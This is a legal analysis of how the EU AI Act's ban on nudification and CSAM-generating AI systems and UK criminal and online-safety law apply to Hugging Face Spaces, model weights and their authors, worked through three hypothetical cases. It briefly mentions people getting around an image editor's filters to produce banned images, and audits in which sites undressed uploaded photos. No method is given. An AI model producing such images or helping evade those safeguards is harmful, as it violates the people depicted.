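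The recitals list the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A plain nude therefore counts, whereas the EU directive on violence against women leaves unclear whether an altered image showing only nudity does. The recitals also weaken the argument that a generated body isn't really the victim's, because they say an image can be realistic without fully matching the person's appearance, as long as it credibly shows the face, voice or body.

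The ban does not cover nudes of invented people, cartoons, or partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts. It would not cover a tool that only puts a colleague in a bikini, even if the result is humiliating. Some of the requests AI Forensics logged were for sexualised poses with clothes on, and many of those would probably not be covered either. Clothes try-on apps and medical simulations are also lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person has consented. A tool may also brighten an existing nude or change its background, provided it does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown.

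Point (bb) covers CSAM as defined in the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Consent is irrelevant, and the recitals include wholly synthetic material, so the child need not be identifiable or even exist. The exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime. The recitals also give the example of testing a system for compliance with the ban, which would help researchers who want to check whether an image editor makes CSAM, but only in countries whose law provides the defence.

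People who use a banned tool privately are mostly outside the Act. The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses the system to make the prohibited material, and the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who undresses his colleague's photograph for himself is therefore not normally a deployer, though he may commit a crime under national law if he shares the result. Someone who makes such images for paying customers is a deployer, and would break the ban even if they made the images by getting around the filters of a lawful image editor. Producing a nude by accident does not violate the ban.

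### Tools made for undressing and tools without safeguards

A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), limits when offering a system is illegal. The ban applies most clearly to a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A Space author who advertises a tool for undressing people has therefore already supplied the main evidence of that purpose.

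The author could reply that the tool is only for people who have consented. According to the recitals, a tool intended for such images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that the user ticks would not reliably demonstrate consent, since it records only the user's claim about someone else.

The ban can also cover systems made for other purposes. A regulator would have to show that the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. It would also have to show that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

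The AI Forensics study is useful evidence on most of these points. Its capability test makes it hard to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable, and the researchers did not have to modify anything. The test is weaker evidence of reproducibility because each model received only one request. Before acting against a particular Space, a regulator should repeat the test several times with different photographs and wording. It would also have to test the Space itself, not just the model.

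The recitals list safeguards a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A provider does not need all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for the specific system and in line with the state of the art, and they must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard is a little more lenient than Article 5(1a), which refers to reliable prevention. If the two conflict, the article should take priority, because recitals explain a law and cannot override it. Still, the lenient reading seems more workable, since no regulator could sensibly demand a filter that never fails.

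A provider who learns that people are getting around a filter must respond. A reasonable response depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. A regulator could reasonably expect faster and more effective corrections from the author of a Space, who can change its code for every future visitor, than from someone who published downloadable software and can't recall the copies.

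The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore had to comply before they had final guidance on what counts as reasonable. The draft supplements general guidelines on prohibited practices from February 2025, which predate the ban. Pingen's (2025) *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes those general guidelines as non-binding. The lack of final guidance matters less for the Spaces in the AI Forensics audit, because most of them had no nudity check of their own. An author who added no safeguards will struggle to argue that their measures were reasonable, unless the underlying model already has good safeguards.

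### Hugging Face's role under the Act

The AI Act gives participants in the supply chain different duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definitions in a version of the Act that includes the new rules.

| Role | Definition in short | Does Hugging Face fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Usually not, because the Space author does this |
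| Importer | Is located in the EU and places on its market a system bearing the name of somebody established outside it | Arguable for the French arm |
| Distributor | Makes a system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer | Probably, when it hosts a working Space |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, except for personal activity | Not when visitors edit photographs |

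The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It does not mention "making available", which means supplying a system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Placing on the market" means making a system available there for the first time. If the Space author places the tool on the market by publishing it, and Hugging Face only keeps it available, Hugging Face does nothing that Article 5 expressly prohibits. The recitals support this reading because they explain the duties of providers and deployers but never mention distributors.

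Hugging Face could reply to a regulator that legislators knew the word "distributor" and chose not to use it in the ban. This is a good argument, especially against a fine, because courts are usually reluctant to interpret a prohibition broadly when the penalties are this large. A regulator would probably have to show that the company had a role other than distributor.

Hugging Face might count as an importer. An importer places a system on the market, which the ban covers. If an author in Brazil published an undressing Space and Hugging Face's Paris company supplied it to Europeans, a regulator could say that the French company had imported it. But users contract with the American parent company, and the author may already have placed the Space on the EU market by making it public worldwide. The argument would depend on what the Paris office does.

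The case for treating Hugging Face as a provider is stronger where it supplies more of the tool. If it added its own interface and computing power to an uploader's weights, as with the ready-made widgets on some model pages, it might count as having built a system and put its own name on it. Hugging Face would also be the provider of any image editor it developed and published in its own name. It would then need safeguards like any other provider, and could not rely on the exemption for information that users supply.

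Running an edit on its processors does not by itself make Hugging Face a deployer. The visitor chooses the photograph and the instruction, and the company does not run the tool for the purpose of making NCII. Even if a regulator persuaded a court that the company "uses" the Space, it would still have to prove that purpose.

### Hobby projects and older tools

Many Space authors publish for fun and earn nothing. This could put them outside the ban, because placing something on the market requires a commercial activity. That reading is more plausible because, under recital 103 of the original AI Act, putting components in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from them. The ban also applies to "putting into service", but this does not clearly cover these authors either. The term covers supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, but most visitors to an undressing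 Space are private individuals and so are not deployers. It also covers own use in the EU, which does not describe a Space open to the public.

A regulator could reasonably answer that supplying a free Space through Hugging Face may be commercial enough, because the definition does not require the commercial activity to be the author's, and Hugging Face sells computing time and subscriptions. It would also be odd if a ban intended for nudification apps excluded any app whose author didn't charge. Until a court decides, though, an amateur author has a better defence than a company that sells credits for undressing people in pictures.

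The ban also seems to cover tools that were available before it applied, which include most of those AI Forensics found in July. Their authors might argue that something can be placed on the market for the first time only once, but this defence seems weak. The amended Act gives some older high-risk systems extra time to comply, but states that this does not affect Article 5. The duty to correct reported misuse also makes most sense for tools that people are already using. If the defence worked, every established nudification site could stay open. A duplicate published after 2 December would probably count as a new system on the market anyway.

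### Open-source licences and bare weights

A Space author cannot avoid the ban by releasing the tool under an open-source licence. Article 2(12) generally excludes free and open-source AI systems from the Act, but the exclusion does not apply to systems that fall under Article 5.

The ban probably doesn't cover downloadable weights, even those that are very good at turning photos of people into nudes, because it applies only to an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. A file of weights can't do anything until somebody loads it into a program. Recital 97 of the original Act states that models are components of AI systems and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The ban probably doesn't cover LoRAs either, for the same reasons.

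The boundary is less clear for a repository that also contains a program to run the weights. If a user can download the files, start the program and upload a photograph, the repository looks much more like a complete system. The recitals' reference to open-source releases suggests that legislators expected the ban to reach at least some downloadable tools. The Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, as Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes, but they do not bind courts.

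This distinction protects publishers of ordinary models, but it also has strange results. Someone could train weights specifically to remove clothes, publish them with an explicit description and leave others to build the interface. That person may not be the provider of any AI system, despite having done the hardest part of the work, whereas someone who quickly adds a web page is.

### The Digital Services Act still applies

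Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the Digital Services Act's liability rules for online intermediaries. A regulator therefore can't hold a host responsible for a user's tool simply because the tool is illegal under the AI Act.

Offering a prohibited AI system fits the DSA's definition of illegal content well. Because of the ban, Hugging Face can now gain actual knowledge of illegal content by reading a page that advertises an undressing tool.

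If Hugging Face then failed to act, it would lose the exemption, but it might still not be liable under the AI Act if it is only a distributor. A regulator could instead argue that leaving the page up after a precise notice breached the DSA's procedural duties. More directly, authorities could order the tool's removal under the AI Act.

### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive responsibility for systems based on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine under the DSA. Grok on X would naturally fall to the AI Office. Most Spaces would not, because Hugging Face is not on the list of very large platforms and a Space's author often uses someone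 else's model.

Hugging Face's Paris office matters less under the AI Act than under the DSA, because market surveillance authorities supervise what is available on their national markets. An Irish or Austrian authority could investigate a Space that people in its country can use, without waiting for a French authority to act. If Hugging Face became a very large platform, the AI Office might take over supervision of Space authors, because Spaces would then be part of one.

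Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, gives the authorities power to demand documents, inspect premises and require a business to end a violation. If there is a serious risk and nothing else would work, Article 14 allows them to order the removal of content about a product from a website, or the display of a warning on it. If the recipient does not comply, the authorities can require online service providers to restrict access to the site. An authority could use these powers to have an undressing Space removed even if its author was anonymous or lived outside Europe. The DSA permits such orders against hosts that are otherwise exempt from liability.

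Violating the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For larger companies, the original Act sets the maximum at whichever amount is higher, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower. A freelancer with €50,000 in annual turnover who published an undressing Space as part of the business would face a fine of at most €3,500, a weak deterrent. The fine would matter much more if a regulator could show that Hugging Face was the provider, especially if Nvidia's purchase went through and Nvidia's turnover counted.

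The Commission says individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Its online complaint tool is for systems that the AI Office supervises, so a woman complaining about an ordinary Space should generally go to her national authority.

Not every country has a competent authority ready. Austria had not named one by 2 December, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland is home to the European headquarters of several large technology companies, but its AI Office was only five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Italy has an agency, but the prime minister has the power to appoint its director, as Cavalli (2026) notes in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*. That bears on the agency's independence, but a politically exposed authority can still close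 down nudification sites.

### Applying the ban to the three cases

In Case A, the general image editor's author is probably violating the ban, unless the ban turns out not to cover hobby projects. The author did not intend the editor for undressing people, but anyone could foresee that use by late 2026, and the editor has no filter. Adding an adequate safeguard would make the editor lawful again, so the author does not have to take it down permanently. The person who trained the underlying model supplied only the weights and is probably not liable under the ban.

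Hugging Face is not liable in Case A until it has specific knowledge, and perhaps not even then. If the colleague sends the Space's address and a screenshot of its output, the moderator can see that the tool undresses people, but still has to decide whether it does so reproducibly and whether its safeguards are inadequate. The company could argue that this requires a detailed legal examination, which a host should not have to carry out in response to a notice. That argument would be weaker if the notice showed several successful attempts and the Space's public code contained no filter. It would be very hard to sustain after a finding by a market surveillance authority.

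In Case B the author is the obvious liable party, because the tool is advertised for undressing people. A filter would make little sense for such a tool, and the author would need a reliable way to obtain consent from the people in the photographs. Once a moderator has read the page, Hugging Face should disable the Space, and an authority could order it to do so. Hugging Face could be fined directly under the AI Act only if it were found to be a provider or importer.

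In either case, the user is not liable under the ban if he made the picture for private reasons. If he made it as part of a business, he is a deployer with a prohibited purpose and would be liable in both cases.

In Case C, perhaps nobody is liable under the ban. The uploader published weights, which are probably not an AI system, and Hugging Face distributed a component. The user built a working system at home, but for his own use. A regulator could argue that he is a provider who put a system into service for his own use, because the Act's exemption for personal activity refers only to deployers. But legislators are unlikely to have meant to regulate hobbyists as providers while exempting them as deployers. The answer could change if the repository contained a complete program for undressing people in images. Its uploader might then be a provider, and Hugging Face would have to remove the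 program after learning what it was.

If the person in the photograph is 14, point (bb) applies to the tools in Cases A and B regardless of consent. The ban probably still does not cover bare weights, although criminal law on CSAM would apply to the image and the user.

### Too narrow, or too hard on open source

Researchers had warned before December that the ban would miss part of the supply chain. *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), recommended extending the rules to the misuse of open-weight models and to gateway sites, which link a named person's profile to a tool for making deepfakes. The researchers searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women members. The researchers found manipulated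 images of only eight members, all women, while 22 members appeared on gateway sites. A ban on AI systems would be hard to apply to gateway sites that only provide links.

Shultz and colleagues also want hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars to be required to exercise due diligence, and to be liable for failing to prevent abuse. For Hugging Face, this would fill the biggest gap in the present ban. The company would have to take reasonable precautions before anyone reported a specific illegal Space. It could also require safeguards from thousands of authors at once, which is much more efficient than having 27 national authorities pursue them one at a time.

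The opposite worry is that the ban will discourage people from publishing useful open models and tools. An amateur who releases an image editor may not have the money to test it against every kind of misuse, and anyone who downloads open code can remove its filter. If that takes one minute, a regulator might decide that removing the filter is not a "significant technical modification" and that the original safeguard was inadequate. The amateur could then be in breach because someone else removed the filter from a copy.

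The law partly addresses this worry. It does not stop anyone from developing a model's technical abilities, it probably does not cover bare weights, and its duty to correct misuse depends on how the provider released the system. The remaining risk falls mainly on people who publish complete, ready-to-run editors. Requiring a basic check from them seems reasonable when the editor runs on a public web page, but is harder to justify for downloadable code that the author no longer controls. The final guidelines would be more useful if they gave examples of both cases.

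### The first days

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an audit conducted with Benjamin Shultz, found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on 2 December. The researchers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that eight of the ten removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box where users confirmed that they had consent. Shultz said the ban was so far working as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

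The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to figures from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation quoted by NewsIreland.EU. One site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be down. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras. It is too early to conclude that the ban has failed, because an investigation takes longer than a day. But the sites' purpose is openly advertised, and authorities had known since July when the ban would start. If regulators are slow to act against these sites, they will probably be even slower to act against general image editors on Hugging Face, because they would have to test each tool and assess its safeguards.

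The Commission took its first announced step under the DSA rather than the new ban. On 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent nudification apps from spreading. It called app stores the main route to such apps and said search engines were another. Hugging Face did not receive a request, and could not have without first being designated a very large service.

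## United Kingdom law on platforms, images and tools

The UK banned nudification tools five months before the EU did. Supplying one has been a crime in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. Making a fake nude of an adult without her consent has been a crime since February, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The police and courts deal with those offences. Platforms must also comply with the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Parliament passed that Act in 2023 mainly with social networks and search engines in mind, and it is poorly suited to a tool that sends each image to only one person.

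### When the Online Safety Act covers a Space

Most of the duties in the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* fall on "user-to-user" services, which it defines as internet services where one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. Hugging Face as a whole easily fits this definition, because its users publish models, Spaces and posts for one another. The Act also applies to an American company if its service has enough of a link with the UK, such as a significant number of users there.

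A regulated service can still contain material that the duties don't cover. Ofcom (2026) explained in February how this works for chatbots, because it was investigating X over Grok's images but not xAI, the company behind Grok. A chatbot is outside the Act if it interacts only with the person using it, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. If a chatbot is within the Act, the illegal content duties cover its output only when users share it with each other or find it through search. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

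An image-editing Space usually works in the same way. In Cases A and B, the Space returns the nude to the man who asked for it and no other user can encounter it, so it is probably not regulated content. If he then posts it in a Hugging Face discussion thread, it becomes regulated content. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the Act treats AI-generated content that users share the same as content people make themselves.

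The Act will cover a few Spaces because of how their authors wrote them, and the difference could be a few lines of code that visitors never read. One example is a Space with a public gallery, where visitors can see each other's recent results. The Act might also cover a Space that saves visitors' photographs for its author to look at, since the author is another user of Hugging Face. The company could reply that the Act is about content people share with each other, not files that one user quietly collects from another.

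The Space's page is user-generated content because one user uploaded it and others can see it, even if the images the Space produces are not.

### Duties that apply to Hugging Face

Since March 2025, every user-to-user service in the UK has had to assess the risk of illegal content, while the EU requires risk assessments only from very large services. This is probably the biggest practical difference between the two systems for a company of Hugging Face's size.

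Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) sets out such a service's other duties, which are strictest for "priority" illegal content, including CSAM and intimate image abuse. The service must take proportionate measures to stop people encountering this content, minimise the time it stays online, and take it down swiftly once aware of it. It must also manage the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences.

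The duty to manage that risk might partly close the gap for private images. Making a sexual image of a child is itself a priority offence, so a person who makes one in a Space is using Hugging Face to commit that offence, even if no one else sees the image. On this reading, Hugging Face would have to include unfiltered image editors in its risk assessment and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. This reading seems reasonable, because the duty is about what people do with the service. But Ofcom, in explaining the chatbot rules, says that the illegal content duties do not cover one-to-one generation, which weighs against this reading.

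The argument is harder to make for images of adults. On 12 January 2026, the government announced that it intended to make creating and requesting intimate images without consent priority offences too. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) confirmed that intention the next month. Once both are priority offences, the colleague in the three test cases can use the same argument as a child's parents.

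The rules are much clearer for nudes that have been posted. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added a takedown deadline to the Online Safety Act, and the deadline has applied since 29 June. Platforms must have systems designed to take down an intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most, after the person shown or their representative reports it. The systems must also remove any copies the platform identifies as the same or substantially the same. The platform can refuse if it considers that the image is not an illegally shared intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the person shown nor their representative.

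The colleague would not need a Hugging Face account to make such a report, because the reporting system must be easy to use for "affected persons" as well as users. She would have to identify the image, give her contact details and declare that the report is truthful. The site's standard report button is an especially bad way to collect this information because it opens a public discussion. Ministers must also designate a registry to give platforms information about intimate images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The registry could help a woman whose picture appears on several sites.

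The 48-hour deadline applies only to content that amounts to the offence of sharing an intimate image without consent. The Space that made the image is a program for making images, not an intimate image itself, so the deadline would not help her get it removed.

Ofcom publishes codes of practice with measures that platforms can take to comply. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 16 November, the government laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on detection technology. Murray (2026) explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that the amendments recommend that relevant services use technology to find previously unidentified CSAM and ban users who generate, share or upload child abuse content.

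The word "generate" may matter for Spaces, since a ban on users who generate CSAM would be useful even if they never posted any. The codes also recommend hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal images. That helps against reposted images but does little about a newly generated nude, because the database has no record of it.

### Pornography and age checks

The Act has separate rules to keep children away from pornography, which require age checks that involve more than ticking a box. Services that publish their own pornographic content have needed these checks since 17 January 2025, and services with user-generated content since 25 July 2025, according to *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026).

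Ofcom says that these rules require an age check for pornographic images that a chatbot generates, even if no other user can see them. It is less clear who would have to check ages for a Space. The rule covers pornography that the provider of a service publishes or displays, and Hugging Face would say that the Space author supplies the tool and decides what it displays. Hugging Face would find this harder to argue about a tool it offered itself, such as its ready-made image widgets.

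Hugging Face looks more exposed over adult material its users upload, such as sample images on model pages. It accepts users from age 13 and permits consensual sexual content behind a warning that visitors can click through. A service that children are likely to use must normally do much more to stop them seeing pornography. Ofcom might therefore find it easier to bring a case over age checks than over nudification.

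Such a case would do little for the colleague. The man who undressed her photograph is an adult and could pass an age check.

### The power to extend the Act to AI services

Ministers could close the gap for one-to-one images under section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows them to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, or that has a part which can. That definition would cover Spaces regardless of who else might see the image.

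Ministers could give AI services the same duties that user-to-user services have on risk assessment, prevention and removal. They could also extend these duties to foreign services with UK links, and exempt particular kinds of AI service. Exemptions could matter a lot to Hugging Face, because most of its Spaces do not edit photographs of people.

The power came into force when the Act became law on 29 April 2026, but it imposes no duties until ministers make regulations. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then. In March, the House of Lords had approved amendments that would have gone further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains.

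### Offences by the person who makes the image

English criminal law now covers making an image, asking for one, sharing one and supplying the tool. These offences differ in what a prosecutor has to prove about the defendant's state of mind:

| Conduct | State of mind | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent | Shared it intentionally, without reasonably believing that the person consented | Since January 2024 |
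| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or requesting one | Acted intentionally, without reasonably believing that the person consented | Since 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a nudification tool | No proof of intent; a reasonable person's view decides what the tool is for | Since 29 June 2026 |
| Making or supplying a tool made or adapted for CSAM | A supplier can escape by proving it neither knew nor had cause to suspect | Not in force in late August 2026 |

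The creation offence covers the main gap left by French law and the EU directive on violence against women. The man in all three test cases commits a crime when he makes the nude, whether he uses a Space or his own computer. The law also covers more images than the EU's ban on nudification systems, because an "intimate" image can show someone wearing only underwear.

The requesting offence most clearly covers a person who asks someone else to make the picture. A prosecutor could argue that typing an instruction into a Space is also a request. This would help if the tool returned an error message instead of a nude, but a prosecutor who has the finished image would not need the argument. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a person can "request" an image from software.

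Making the image is a crime, so helping somebody make it can be one too. Unlike in France, a prosecutor would not have to wait for the user to share the image, but would still need evidence that somebody at Hugging Face knew or believed the company was assisting an offence.

The rules on images of children are stricter. Ofcom notes that possessing an intimate or sexual image of someone under 18 is illegal, whether or not the image is artificial.

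A court will be able to order an offender to delete the images and remove them from internet services, but this power had not come into force by late August. It will not apply to offences committed before it comes into force.

### The offence of supplying a nudification tool

Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that the government's first proposals put criminal responsibility on individuals and did not cover the AI models. The tool offence came later, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which inserted section 66I into the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

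A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A purported intimate image is roughly a fake that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. This wording easily covers model weights and LoRAs. A person who publishes weights specifically adapted to undress people may therefore commit an offence in England even if the EU's ban on AI systems does not apply.

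The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the supplier provided the tool for use as a generator of such images. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to misuse it. An author can't escape liability by writing "for artistic purposes only" on a page full of before-and-after pictures of undressed women, because a reasonable person would also consider the pictures, the name of the tool and probably where the author advertised it.

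The basic offence does not mention consent, so a tool that makes nudes only of people who have agreed to them is still a generator of purported intimate images. To rely on a defence, its author must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. As under the EU ban, a tick-box would almost certainly not be enough, but a system that verified the consent of the person in the photograph might be.

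The offence is harder to apply to general image editors, because almost any capable editor can produce a nude and the offence depends on what the author supplies it for. A reasonable person would probably conclude that a background-removal tool was supplied by its author for editing photographs. They might conclude otherwise if the author read the Space's logs, found that most visitors were using it to undress women in photographs, and did nothing. The author has no duty to include a filter as such, but the lack of one is relevant as part of the circumstances, or because it defeats the defence.

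The EU ban is stricter on this point, because it can cover an unfiltered general editor whatever the author supplies it for.

### What protects a host

The 2026 Act conditionally protects internet service providers, which it defines broadly enough to include any service available over the internet. A provider does not commit the tool offence by storing information from a user who is not acting under its authority or control, as long as it meets two conditions. The provider must not have known, when the user uploaded the information, that it was or contained a generator of purported intimate images. Once the provider does know, it must promptly remove the information or disable access to it, though the Act doesn't define "promptly".

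This resembles the EU's exemption for hosts, but it leaves less room to argue that the illegality was not apparent, because it is enough for the host to know that the tool is a generator of such images. In Case B, Hugging Face could not delay removing the Space while its lawyers considered whether the author had a defence.

The protection for storing information may leave a serious gap for Spaces, because Hugging Face also runs the program. Separate protections cover transmitting data and keeping temporary copies, but not if the provider modifies the information. A prosecutor could argue that the company supplied a nudification service, not just stored one, when its processors turned a clothed photograph into a nude.

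Hugging Face would have a good argument against liability for the period before it knew about the Space, because it provides the same processors for every kind of tool and a reasonable person would not think it supplied them for making fake nudes. The argument would be much weaker if a moderator had read the advertisement and left the Space running.

The offence covers acts abroad by UK nationals and organisations formed under UK law, but Hugging Face, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, so a prosecutor would probably also have to argue that letting a visitor in London use the Space amounted to supplying it in England. That is a natural reading of "supply", but a court might not accept it, particularly if everyone who made the relevant decisions was in New York or Paris.

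If the company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. Another section, in force since 29 June, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. This section covers companies formed abroad, but it does not apply if all the conduct took place outside the UK and would not have been an offence had the organisation done it itself.

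### Tools for making images of children

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence for child sexual abuse image generators. It will be illegal to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Possession matters here because a host could be said to possess every file on its servers. The host has a defence if it proves that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. It also has the same protection for stored information as under the nudification offence. A general image editor would probably not count as a generator, even though it might well produce CSAM on request, because its author neither made nor adapted it for that purpose.

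In late August 2026, the official text still marked these sections as not in force. The nudification offence can't fully replace them in the meantime because it covers only tools for making images of adults. But a tool that undresses children will nearly always undress adults as well, so prosecutors may still be able to use the offence.

The Act also allows ministers to create a defence for people they authorise to test whether tools make illegal images. The defence could cover both CSAM and fake intimate images of adults, but it does not protect anyone until ministers make regulations and authorise the testers.

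### Ofcom's enforcement

There is no public record of Ofcom taking action against Hugging Face as of early December 2026. Ofcom's other cases give some idea of how it might.

In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for not using proper age checks to keep children away from pornography. The case was part of a programme on age checks that Ofcom had opened that January, described in *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). The fine was not for undressing people, so the site could in principle have complied by checking visitors' ages and continuing to produce nude images of women for adults. Since June 2026, the operator of such a site would also risk prosecution under the new tool offence.

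The fine was small even compared with Ofcom's other fines. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine for another pornography provider without age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million and 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, so the percentage applies only when that revenue exceeds £180 million.

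Ofcom's cases against file-sharing services are a closer match for Hugging Face, since those services also store files that users upload. In October 2025 Ofcom (2025) reported that two of them had started using hash matching to detect CSAM after Ofcom raised serious concerns, and that it had closed their cases without further action. Four others blocked UK visitors instead, and Ofcom closed those cases too. Hugging Face could also block UK users, but it would lose far more legitimate users than an obscure file-sharing site would.

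The same update shows that Ofcom can act before it proves that a platform failed to protect anyone. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not supplying its illegal content risk assessment and not answering a separate question about its revenue. As an easy first step, Ofcom could ask Hugging Face for its risk assessment and check whether it mentions image-editing Spaces.

Fines are difficult to collect from foreign companies with no assets in the UK, as Ofcom's head of online safety acknowledged in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. It can currently do this only while the site is still breaking its duties, so an unpaid fine alone is not enough. Griffiths suggested changing this and giving Ofcom the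 power to order urgent interim measures without going to court. A court would probably be very reluctant to block all of Hugging Face over a small share of its Spaces.

The largest relevant case is Ofcom's investigation of X. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, after people used Grok to make and share sexual images on the platform. Ofcom asked whether X had properly assessed the risks, protected its users and removed illegal images quickly.

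On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could be used to view pornography without an age check, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children. The investigation was still open in early December, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which gives a company the chance to respond to the alleged breaches, but it had promised another update before the end of the year.

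A decision against X would help show how carefully a platform must assess an image generator before offering it. It would be less relevant to Spaces, because Grok's images appeared publicly on X. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, may set a more useful precedent, because data protection law can apply even if only one person sees the image. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering whether they had adequate safeguards against using people's personal data to generate harmful images.

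### Applying UK law to the three cases

In Case A, the user commits an offence by making the nude of his colleague. The editor's author and Hugging Face are probably not guilty of the tool offence, because a reasonable person would see an ordinary photo editor, though the author is probably violating the EU's ban. Hugging Face's duties under the Online Safety Act are less certain. It should already have a risk assessment, and leaving image editors out of that assessment would be hard to defend after July 2026, but Ofcom may lack the power to require a filter for private images until ministers make the new regulations. If the user posts the nude on Hugging Face and the colleague reports it, the company should remove the picture within 48 hours.

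In Case B, the Space's author is very likely committing the tool offence, at least if they are in England or are a UK national. Hugging Face is protected for storing the Space until it knows what the Space is, and must then remove it promptly. It is less clearly protected for running the tool. The advertisement may also be illegal content under the Online Safety Act, because offering to supply a nudification tool is a crime. This is uncertain because section 99 did not add the offence to the priority list, and offences outside that list count only if the victim or intended victim is an individual.

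In Case C, the user is just as guilty as in the other two cases, because the creation offence does not depend on where the software runs. The Online Safety Act does not cover his use of a program on his own computer, and the power to regulate AI services would not change that, because such a program is not an internet service. Hosting general-purpose weights is lawful. If their author adapted them to undress people, the author may be guilty of the tool offence, and Hugging Face would have to remove the file promptly after finding out. The host protection fits this case best, because Hugging Face only stores the file and sends it to people who ask for it.

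If the colleague were a 14-year-old girl, making and keeping the image would both be crimes in all three cases. Ofcom would have a much stronger argument for requiring filters in Cases A and B, because of Hugging Face's duty to manage the risk of priority offences. Once section 72 is in force, the company could also commit an offence by keeping a Space or a set of weights after learning that someone had adapted it to make sexual images of children.

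## United States and Australian law

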